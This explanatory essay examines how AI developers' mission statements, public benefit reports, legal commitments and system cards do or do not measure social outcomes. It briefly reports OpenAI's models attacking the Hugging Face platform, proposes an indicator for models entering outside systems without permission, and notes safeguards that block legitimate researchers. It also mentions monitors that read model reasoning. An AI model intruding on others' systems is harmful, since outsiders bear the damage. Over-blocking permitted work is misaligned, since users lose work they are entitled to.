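# Measuring social outcomes in AI developers' impact reports, system cards and safety frameworks

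## How a mission statement differs from a measured outcome

Companies that train large artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish mission statements, test results for new models, rules for handling dangerous capabilities, incident reports and figures on what their products do for people. Regulators, journalists, investors and customers search these documents for evidence of how AI affects society. Much of the text cannot provide that evidence, because the companies wrote it to state an aim, make a promise or describe software.

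An outcome is a change in people's lives or surroundings, for example in health, learning, income or emissions. To measure one, a researcher has to decide what to count, count it, and work out how much of the change the AI system caused.

### Five kinds of document

A mission statement declares a company's purpose but includes no measure that could show the company had failed to achieve it. Founders or directors usually write it when they set the company up, and it addresses recruits, investors, governments and the public at once. Some developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies that must by law balance investors' interests with a stated public benefit, so their declared purpose also carries a legal duty.

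A safety framework is more specific. It is a developer's published set of rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a rule requires a stated action. Safety and policy staff ideally write the framework before the models it governs exist, and revise it as they learn more. They write it for regulators, for outside evaluators, and for the company's engineers, who have to follow it.

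A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card covers the developer's tests, the known risks and the safeguards, mainly for researchers and for businesses that may build on the model. Few people outside the company have used the model by then, so the card can describe how the model behaved in tests but can contain little about its effects on later users.

A developer, or an outsider such as a user or a researcher, writes an incident report after a system has caused harm or come close to it. The readers are the people affected, regulators, and other developers whose systems may have the same weakness.

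In an impact report, a company claims to show what its products or conduct have changed in the world. It writes the report for policymakers and the general public after the products have been in use for some time. However, a company can call a document an impact report and fill it with counts of users, grants and partnerships instead of evidence of such changes.

### How reporting moved past the release date

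The system card developed from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each trained model they release. The template had nine sections, from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. The main requirement was that developers report test results separately by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups, because a face recognition system can have a good average score and still fail on darker-skinned women.

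Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to include metrics that reflect a model's "potential" real-world impacts. "Potential" is accurate because the numbers on a card come from test datasets. They also included people affected by the model among the card's readers. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than affected people.

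The two sample cards in the 2018 paper covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, each with one task. Generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, have no such fixed task. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) is a guide to evaluating these models, written after workshops that began with thirty experts. It defines social impact as a system's effect on people and society over any period, with a focus on active, measurable, harmful impacts, which leaves little room for benefits.

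In "Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society", Solaiman and colleagues separate what an evaluator can examine in a "base system", which has no application yet, from what needs a social setting. They list seven categories for base systems: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, uneven performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of data work and content moderation. They list five broader categories for society, including concentration of authority, and labour and creativity. They warn that tests without context give only narrow insight, and they found no official standard for which impacts to evaluate or how to evaluate them.

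Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, then asked what developers disclose after release. In a 2025 progress report, Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed twelve providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. They looked for four practices:

- sharing information on how people use the models;
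- enabling and sharing research on indicators of societal impact, such as labour and environmental effects;
- reporting incidents and disclosing violations of the provider's policies;
- sharing user feedback.

Pratt and Tanjaya split these practices into eighteen smaller processes and rated most of them by how many providers had adopted them in November 2024. They rated only two "high", meaning that at least seven of the twelve providers had adopted them. These were disclosing resources or funding for work on societal impacts and explaining how users can send feedback. They rated reporting on labour and on the environment "low", meaning that at most three providers did it or that attempts were only partial. No provider systematically reported incidents to a third party.

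The follow-up, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers thirteen providers and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The leading providers have made significant progress on sharing usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest of the field has made only limited progress on incidents and violations. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and about possible effects on jobs, but it still does not know the prevalence of harms, meaning the share of users, messages or outputs that show a given problem in a given period. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

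The two reports are not strictly comparable because the list of companies changed. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek for the follow-up, which were not on the 2025 list, and no longer lists BigCode and Inflection. The number of processes rose from eighteen to nineteen. The "significant" and "moderate" ratings should be treated with some care, since companies supply 53% of the revenue of the assessor, Partnership on AI, and seven of the thirteen providers are among its partners. The finding about unknown harms, however, is not flattering to any of them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a worse trend in a separate annual index, which scores a different set of thirteen companies and shows that overall transparency has fallen since 2024.

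### From input to impact

A provider that hosts its own AI service can easily collect usage figures from its servers. Effects on people occur elsewhere, and they come later in the chain of inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impacts that evaluators of development aid use to plan and judge projects. Inputs are the money, staff and data that go into a project, and activities are the work the staff do with the money and data. Outputs are the resulting products and services, which for an AI company include answers, tests run and accounts banned. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* describes outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of outputs, usually changes in behaviour or organisation. Outcomes lead to lasting impacts, which can be negative or unintended, according to the OECD/IsDB *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation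 and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024).

FarmerChat, a chatbot that advises smallholder farmers on crops, livestock, fertiliser and pests, has evidence for nearly every link in the chain from inputs to outcomes. The inputs from its maker, Digital Green, are money, a language model and farming experts' time. The activities include fine-tuning the model (training it further for this purpose) and reviewing real conversations. The outputs are the chatbot's answers. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reports 16 million interactions and around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, or about ten interactions per farmer.

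An outcome would be a change in how a farmer plants or fertilises. In a survey in Kenya, around seven in ten users said they had taken practical action on their farm because of the advice. Lasting impact would mean better harvests or higher incomes, for example. Evidence of this is not yet available, but Digital Green is running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux.

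The *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, which the Center for Global Development and two partner organisations released in April 2026, sets out four levels of evaluation. Evaluators ask whether the model performs, whether the product keeps its users, whether users think or behave differently, and whether development outcomes improve. The Center for Global Development notes that technical teams often overlook the final level, while impact evaluators may neglect the technology. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) describes technical benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score, as useful but excludes them from impact evaluation.

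### Proxies, denominators, baselines and counterfactuals

A proxy is something easier to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. FarmerChat users who opened its visual stories had longer sessions on average, and a product team might well use session length as a proxy for usefulness. But the Center for Global Development points out that a long session could also reflect confusion. An outcome indicator is a defined quantity, with a method and a denominator, that tracks an outcome. All indicators are approximate, according to the OECD/IsDB glossary, even good ones. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem like those social scientists face, and they want people with different perspectives to take part in debates about the concepts involved.

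A denominator is the total against which a reader can set a count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts recorded AI incidents at 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Without a total such as the number of users or hours of use, nobody can tell from those two numbers whether AI became more dangerous or merely more common. (Better record-keeping would push the count up as well.)

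A baseline is the situation before the product was introduced, or at the start of the period being measured. When Digital Green cut its lengthy registration form, sign-up completion improved by 21% over the baseline, which was the completion rate with the old form. Baselines for AI can be hard to find. The UK Government guidance notes that AI sometimes makes an entirely new activity possible, and advises evaluators to document current practice before the system is introduced.

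The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system. People often confuse it with the baseline, and the difference can be large. Suppose that farmers who use an advice app harvested 10 bags of maize last year and 13 this year. Against the baseline they gained three bags. Suppose also that similar farmers without the app went from 10 bags to 12, because the rains were good. The estimated effect of the app is then

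(13 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 1 bag.

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the app. A randomised trial needs a weaker assumption because chance decides who gets the product, so the groups should be alike on average. Software suits such trials because evaluators can randomise who gets access, who gets it early, or who is encouraged to use it. Under the UK guidance, evaluators should consider these options first.

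### Five questions for a developer's sentence

The test below is original to this reference, though it is based partly on the evaluation practice just described. No standards body has adopted it. It applies to one sentence at a time because a document usually mixes aims, promises and measurements.

1. Does the sentence name an indicator? "Safe" and "beneficial" do not qualify until the writer specifies what to count.
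2. Does it give a baseline and a denominator? A percentage needs a "of what", and an improvement needs a "since when".
3. Could someone repeat the method? That takes the definitions, the sample and the scoring rules.
4. Does a stated result trigger a stated action? A rule in a safety framework should have this form: if tests show a certain capability, the company will not release the model until a certain safeguard is in place.
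5. Can an outsider obtain the evidence? For some facts this depends wholly on the developer. Only developers can report with authority on where training data came from or what moderation labour a model required, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found, and their own reporting on social impacts is sparse.

The test works on any organisation's statements. The examples here are two from Partnership on AI and two about FarmerChat. The Partnership's mission is for AI to be "built to benefit and empower as many people as possible". In July 2026 it announced the Global AI Progress Hub, an online record of what organisations do to make AI trustworthy, and committed to opening it to the public in spring 2027 (Partnership on AI, 2026).

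The benchmark score is FarmerChat's recall, roughly the share of correct responses that the model retrieves. Fine-tuning raised it from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one set of crop questions. The prevalence figure comes from the Kenyan survey, in which about three in ten users did not report acting on the advice, a problem worth measuring for an advice service.

| | Mission | Commitment | Benchmark score | Prevalence figure |
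|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | None | Whether the hub is open | Average recall | Share of users reporting no action |
| Baseline and denominator | Neither | Closed at the time of the promise; a single event needs no denominator | Baseline of 0.26; the denominator is the set of correct responses | Surveyed users in Kenya; no baseline |
| Repeatable method | No | Yes, by visiting the site | Only with the questions and scoring rules | Only with the questionnaire and sampling method |
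| Result triggers action | No | No | No | No |
| Evidence open to outsiders | None to obtain | Yes, once the date arrives | Not in the published account | Not in the published account |

The mission statement meets none of the criteria in the table. A mission statement is meant to give direction, so this is a problem only when someone cites it as an achievement.

The commitment is much easier to check, because by the summer of 2027 anyone with a web browser will be able to see whether the Partnership kept it. But it concerns an output. The hub could open on time without changing how any company behaves or how any person lives, and the Partnership would still have kept its promise. Outsiders can also check whether a developer kept a promise to publish a system card with every model, or to run a certain test before release, but these promises don't measure outcomes either.

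FarmerChat's recall score has a baseline, but it measures the model's performance rather than outcomes for farmers. A score just above 0.5 means the model still misses nearly half of the correct responses, and even a farmer who gets a perfect answer may not be able to afford the seed.

The survey figure comes closest to an outcome because it concerns what farmers did. But it is self-reported, and satisfied users may be more likely to answer a survey. Some farmers might have taken the same steps anyway, on a neighbour's advice. The published account does not say how many farmers were surveyed, and one of its two authors is the chief executive of Digital Green. They describe such evidence as a reason to fund a randomised trial, not a substitute for one.

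Digital Green also did not say beforehand what it would do if only three in ten users acted on the advice, so a poor result would not have broken any commitment. Similarly, a developer can publish a careful estimate of how many users its product harms and still leave the product unchanged, unless a framework or law attaches a consequence to that number.

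## OpenAI and Anthropic: reporting progress on a public-benefit mission

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), so the law requires each board to tell stockholders periodically how well the company has promoted its mission, the public benefit named in its founding document. But each board decides what to measure, and the missions give little guidance.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned that business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27% (Fortune, 2026). The foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors.

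### Two missions without a measure

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits the company "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Lévesque, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to settle the terms of its restructuring, and agreed in it that the public benefit corporation (PBC) would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

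Neither sentence can be scored with the five-question test. "Benefit" could mean income, health, free time or survival, and a company could do well on one of these and badly on another, so neither sentence provides an indicator. OpenAI's sentence has something like a denominator, since "all of humanity" is about eight billion people, but it gives no count to compare with that number and no starting date. Without an indicator, outsiders have no method to repeat and no specific evidence to request. Neither company promises to do anything if the benefits fail to appear.

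Both missions also leave unclear when progress should be measured. Anthropic's board can answer a bad year by pointing to later decades, because the company's mission is "long-term". OpenAI's mission concerns AGI, which has no agreed definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring. If OpenAI chooses the definition, it also controls when anyone can begin to check its progress on the mission.

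### How OpenAI's wording changed

American charities describe their mission each year on a tax return called Form 990. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) points out that this description has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Willison collected OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. Fortune counted six changes of wording in nine filings.

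In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI stated its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. In its filing for 2023, the goal was AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, omitted the word "safely". The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, treats this as a significant shift. The OpenAI Foundation's current mission statement also omits the clause about financial return.

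OpenAI removed safety from the mission statement in its tax filing, but elsewhere in the filing it described grants for AI safety research and steps towards safe deployment. Fortune's report that OpenAI had removed all references to safety is therefore true only of the mission statement. OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI, so safety became part of the means rather than the goal. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's mission is the one in its certificate of incorporation, not the one on the tax form, and the restructuring was to leave it unchanged.

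Dropping the word "safely" from its mission statement may well reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it made little difference to measurement, because the old statement gave no way to tell whether AI was benefiting humanity safely.

### What Delaware requires

Section 366 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter is more demanding than a mission statement. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The statement must include:

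1. the objectives the board has set for promoting that benefit and those interests;
2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

The standards and the factual information are close to an indicator and a result. However, the board chooses the standards, and the section does not require a baseline, a denominator or a counterfactual. Suppose a board sets the objective of widening access to AI, adopts the number of free accounts as its standard, reports that the number doubled and concludes that the company succeeded. The statement would contain all four items, but stockholders could not tell from it whether any account holder was better off.

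A company's certificate or bylaws may require it to report more often, publish the statement, or use a third-party standard or certification, but all of these are optional. Some press accounts get this wrong, including one in The Conversation, which wrote that a PBC must issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public. The same article correctly stated that the board decides what to report.

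Section 365 requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over that duty. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The subchapter has no comparable provision for suing over a late or empty statement under section 366.

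The two thresholds are far apart for companies of this size. Not For Private Gain puts the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. If that is still 26% of the company, then 2% is worth about $15 billion, and few holders other than Microsoft and the Foundation could sue alone. Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion in its share offering, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so once it is listed, holders of $2 million in shares, or one 750,000th of the company, could bring a case. They would probably find it hard to win, because a court will uphold a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Directors also owe no duty under these provisions to the people who are supposed to benefit.

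The PBC form gives directors more freedom to turn down money for the public's sake. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much money that refusing would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation. But the freedom to refuse such an offer does not help anyone find out whether the public benefited.

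### Clause 17 of the California memorandum

OpenAI has a second reporting duty that Anthropic does not. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, so he had to decide whether to object to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. In clause 17 of the memorandum of 27 October 2025, OpenAI agreed that the public benefit corporation would provide "fully public reports at least annually that demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware's attorney general obtained a matching commitment.

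| | Section 366 | Clause 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every Delaware PBC | OpenAI's PBC |
| Readers | Stockholders; the public only if the company so provides | The public |
| Frequency | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Measurement | Standards of the board's choosing, with facts based on them | Not specified |
| Outside certification | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Enforcement | No specific provision for suing over the statement | Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco |

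OpenAI could satisfy clause 17 by publishing a promotional account of its products every autumn, and disclose its actual standards only to its stockholders, in a separate document every second year. It would be more sensible to publish a single document containing all four statutory items, which neither text prevents.

The wording of clause 17 is also a little odd, because a company cannot "demonstrate" progress it has not made. The clause does not specify what OpenAI should publish after a year in which things got worse.

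California's officials will know more than the public about OpenAI's progress towards its mission. Under clause 18 of the memorandum, OpenAI must give the attorney general's office timely information on that progress, and senior members of the PBC are available to meet the office every quarter. The memorandum gives ordinary users no role in enforcing it.

### The first report

Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had published no report under clause 17, and expected one soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 also found none. OpenAI may have posted a report without publicity. It could also dispute the deadline, since the clause gives no date for the first report, though "at least annually" most naturally means it was due by late October 2026. OpenAI's reporting can't be tested against section 366 or the five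 questions until a report appears.

Another promise in the memorandum was much easier to check, because it set a number and a deadline and anyone could look up whether OpenAI had met them. Clause 14 required OpenAI to ensure within one year that at least one more director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, sat only on the nonprofit's board. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can delay or halt the release of a model. Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

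The coalition asked OpenAI to cover eight topics in its first report:

- what counts as a "safety and security" decision, on which directors may consider only the mission;
- when and how the Safety and Security Committee has used its powers, including any part it played before OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026;
- what money, staff and technology the committee receives, in specific numbers;
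- how the company informed the committee of safety and security incidents;
- how directors who sit on both boards manage their divided loyalties;
- how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first;
- whether the nonprofit's control would survive a share offering;
- how the PBC decides which directors count as independent.

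These requests are almost entirely about governance, which makes sense for a group that wants to find out whether OpenAI is keeping its agreement. Readers could usefully track the figures on the committee's resources from year to year, but those are inputs, and a count of delayed releases would be an output. OpenAI could answer all eight requests without giving any evidence about health, income, learning or safety outside the company. The coalition comes closer to outcomes in an appendix, where it asks OpenAI to make the case that its charitable spending furthers the mission.

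The coalition's audit shows how little outsiders can check. The coalition reviewed twenty commitments and rated OpenAI "compliant" on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, the latter usually because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and placed the other four in between or left them open. One of the five "compliant" ratings rests on court testimony from May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. The public might not know about these requests without the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, and it still does not know when or why the committee made them.

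*OpenAI Report Card*, a website that other critics put online around the agreement's first anniversary, grades the company's conduct subject by subject. The campaigners did not try to measure social outcomes. They found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. They also wrote that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring, a claim that goes further than a tax filing for 2024 can support. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, has pressed Bonta, the state's Attorney General, over some of the same conflicts of interest. His office has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

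### Anthropic's report and its share offering

Anthropic has published a report. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) came out in October, shortly before the company filed for its share offering, and the company plans one every year. In frequency and openness this goes beyond what Delaware requires. The report has five "pillars", each of which describes a desired state of the world:

- the technical problems of AI safety are solved;
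- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law;
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability;
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing;
- everyone shares in AI's benefits.

The pillars can serve as objectives under section 366. Each would still need a standard, such as a rule for deciding when a technical problem of AI safety counts as solved.

In her foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "concrete proof of our progress". Her examples are more specific than the mission, but some are closer to measuring outcomes than others. She writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a full day. This example has an indicator, the time taken to produce a report, and a baseline, though "up to" a full day is a maximum and not an average.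 Faster reports may help health workers contain an outbreak, but the relevant outcome would be fewer infections or deaths.

Security teams also used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them", in Amodei's words. A flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, so the share that maintainers have repaired would be more informative than the number found. The phrase about attackers is a counterfactual claim, and supporting it would require evidence about what attackers were likely to find on their own.

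The example from Burkina Faso is the most promising. Staff working with the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, had Claude turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762, less than 30%, had delivered with a health worker present. Attended birth is a real health indicator, and here it has a denominator. But the figure describes the clinics and doesn't measure Claude's effect on them. The team is still investigating the gap, and some of the women may not have been due yet or may have given birth elsewhere.

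Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes a passage from the report in which Anthropic admits that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate security and biology researchers, and that its review of applications for wider access can take days or weeks. The company could report review times every year.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, on 26 October. In its regulatory filings, the company pledges to pursue humanity's long-term benefit and describes a governance structure meant to protect that mission from financial pressure. Experts told Ortutay that these mechanisms leave the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if public benefit became costly.

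Anthropic's governance structure mostly determines who will use that leeway. KSL reported that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on certain other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust also wrote the closing commentary in the public benefit report. That commentary may well be frank, but it cannot replace third-party evaluation because the trustees choose most of the directors who set the company's objectives.

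Lévesque is more pessimistic than the experts in Ortutay's article. She argues that the leading developers, whatever their legal form, all eventually resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. Kolter's two delays are slight evidence against this, though nobody outside OpenAI can say what they cost. A public record of such decisions, including the money at stake in each, would settle the matter better than another comparison of charters.

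### Money pledged and outcomes achieved

Both companies also point to the sums they will give away. Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic and may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the company matches equity that employees donate. Altogether, roughly 20% of the shares are set aside for the public good, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Those shares would be worth $300 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

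The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, up from the $7.6 million that the nonprofit granted in 2024, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. But $1 billion is only about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake in the company. As Not For Private Gain points out, a private foundation would have to pay out 5%, which would be about $10 billion.

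All these amounts are inputs and don't show outcomes. A share pledge is even further from an outcome than a cash grant, because its value moves with the market. If Anthropic's share price doubled, its contribution to the public good would double by this measure. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, made the related point that tax forms are poorly suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission.

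### What a usable report would contain

A usable PBC report would cover the four items in section 366, pass the five-question test and be public. The board would choose its indicators and comparison groups before the year began and keep them for several years, so that it could not drop any that gave unfavorable results.

The table gives three invented examples. Two measure benefits and one measures harm, since the law also covers people whom the company's conduct affects.

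| Objective | Indicator | Comparison | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer births at clinics that use AI dashboards | Births with a health worker present, as a share of prenatal patients whose due date has passed | The same clinics before the dashboards, and similar clinics without them | No extension to new clinics until an outside review |
| Better pay for workers in a retraining scheme that the company funds | Median earnings one year after the course | Applicants who lost a lottery for places | Money moves to another scheme |
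| No harm to outsiders from testing models | Outside organisations whose systems a model entered without permission, per million test runs | The previous year | Tests of that kind stop until an outside reviewer approves the repairs |

If attended births rose from 29% to 40% at clinics with dashboards and from 29% to 36% at similar clinics without them, a difference-in-differences calculation would attribute four percentage points of the increase to the dashboards. A health ministry could check this claim, which is narrower than "benefiting humanity".

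The company may not notice every intrusion, so a low number on the harm indicator could mean either careful testing or poor monitoring. The report should therefore also give the share of known intrusions that the company discovered before the victim did.

Clinic surveys cannot measure some effects, such as whether AI strengthens democracy, and a board that reported only what it could easily count might neglect its largest risks. For those risks, it could instead report which releases it delayed, on what evidence, and how much revenue the delays cost. Neither company needs a new law to do this, because section 366 lets a PBC require annual publication and outside certification in its own bylaws.

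## System cards: what 186 model release reports measured

Developers publish system cards much more often than public benefit reports, which appear once a year at most. OpenAI published at least four new cards, updates and addenda between 3 September and 17 November 2026. Developers report many of their numbers in system cards, so the cards are an obvious place to look for measured effects on society.

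*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, first appeared in November 2025. It compares what developers published alongside 186 models with 248 sources that came out after the models' release.

### How the researchers scored the reports

Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected technical reports, model and system cards, blog posts and press releases, and treated everything from one launch as a single report. Of the 248 later sources, 211 came entirely from evaluators independent of the developer and 17 came entirely from developers. In the remaining 20, a developer tested its own model alongside its rivals' models.

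They scored each report on the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues had proposed for a base system, using a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0: the developer reports no evaluation;
- 1: the developer mentions one vaguely, as in "we check for bias";
- 2: the developer gives a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, but little about the method;
- 3: the developer gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context.

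A developer could score a 1 for environmental and financial costs just by reporting which chips it used and how long they ran, because others could estimate the costs from that. Prices charged to customers did not count.

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Pairs of them independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85%. Some of the study's coauthors disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations it covered, and Solaiman was one of the study's advisers.

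The scale measures how much a developer discloses. A detailed account of how badly a model handles Amharic earns a 3, and an unpublished result earns a 0 however good it is. The researchers also left out Solaiman's broader categories for people and society, because those effects depend on how customers use a model. A developer could therefore get a perfect score without reporting any outcomes.

### What was missing

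| Category | Share of the 186 reports with nothing on it | Average score of companies' reports (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 |
| Uneven performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.30 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.13 |

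Sensitive content was the best-covered category, yet half of the reports contained nothing on it. Only 15 of the 186 contained anything on the people who label training data and screen harmful material. Google had the highest average score of any developer, at 1.30, which is closer to a vague mention than to a concrete result. Meta averaged 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI scored zero in every category for all three of its models.

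Reuel and colleagues found an average score of 0.77 for developers' own reporting and 2.64 for third-party reporting. The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers found third-party work by searching for papers and leaderboards on each category, excluding papers that had not been peer-reviewed. An outside study of bias therefore got no zero for leaving out carbon emissions, whereas a release report got a zero for every category it left out. The gap remained large in six of the seven categories after a statistical model adjusted for year, region and type of organisation, but the model could not correct for how the papers were selected.

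Reporting on environmental impact has declined most clearly. The average score fell from 2.25 for the four reports in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias also fell at some companies. Meta reported on it in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its latest release in the sample. The trend across all developers is less steady, since the average score for bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then jumped to 1.09 in the third. There are so few models per quarter that two or three detailed reports can change the average a lot.

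### Facts that only developers have

Outsiders can test a model for stereotypes by prompting it, but they can't find out this way where the training data came from, how many people labelled it, in which countries and for what pay, what the training cost, or which data centres were used. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluation of moderation labour. Outsiders' estimates of what Google's and Anthropic's models cost scored 1 out of 3 on average.

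The researchers found 101 third-party evaluations of sensitive content in Anthropic's models, but none of the models' environmental impact. They found 18 environmental evaluations for Google's models, probably because anyone can download some of these models, run them and measure the electricity they use. Google has also published energy and water figures per prompt. Even developers may lack the information they need to calculate emissions, because the emissions from a unit of electricity depend on where the data centre is. One interviewee complained that some computing providers will not give their zip code.

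To learn why developers publish so little, the researchers interviewed ten people who build, evaluate or govern models. Five worked at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that companies play down bias in the current political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies "just don't report anything".

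Sensitive content gets more attention because it is easier to define and because companies fear for their reputation. A chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its developer immediately, which the pay of data labellers in other countries rarely does.

Some interviewees offered the more innocent explanation that good methods and staff are lacking. This is plausible for privacy and labour, but much less convincing for the environment, because several developers used to report their environmental impact in detail and then stopped. The researchers found the ten interviewees through their own contacts, and all ten lived in North America or Europe, so the interviews can suggest motives but can't show how common each one is.

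### The GPT-6.2 card, sorted

The 186 reports are from 2025 or earlier. System cards have since changed and now devote much of their space to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which the study did not score. A current example is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which covers the larger GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. Its main measurements fall into four groups, two of them large.

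| Group | Examples | How full |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour under test | Success at exploiting software flaws; help with biological threats; skill at AI research; honesty about obstacles in its work | Full |
| Safeguard performance | Resistance to users who try to get around the rules; success of monitors that read the model's reasoning | Well filled |
| Observed use | OpenAI staff's use of the models before release | Thin |
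| Social outcome | None among the main results | Empty |

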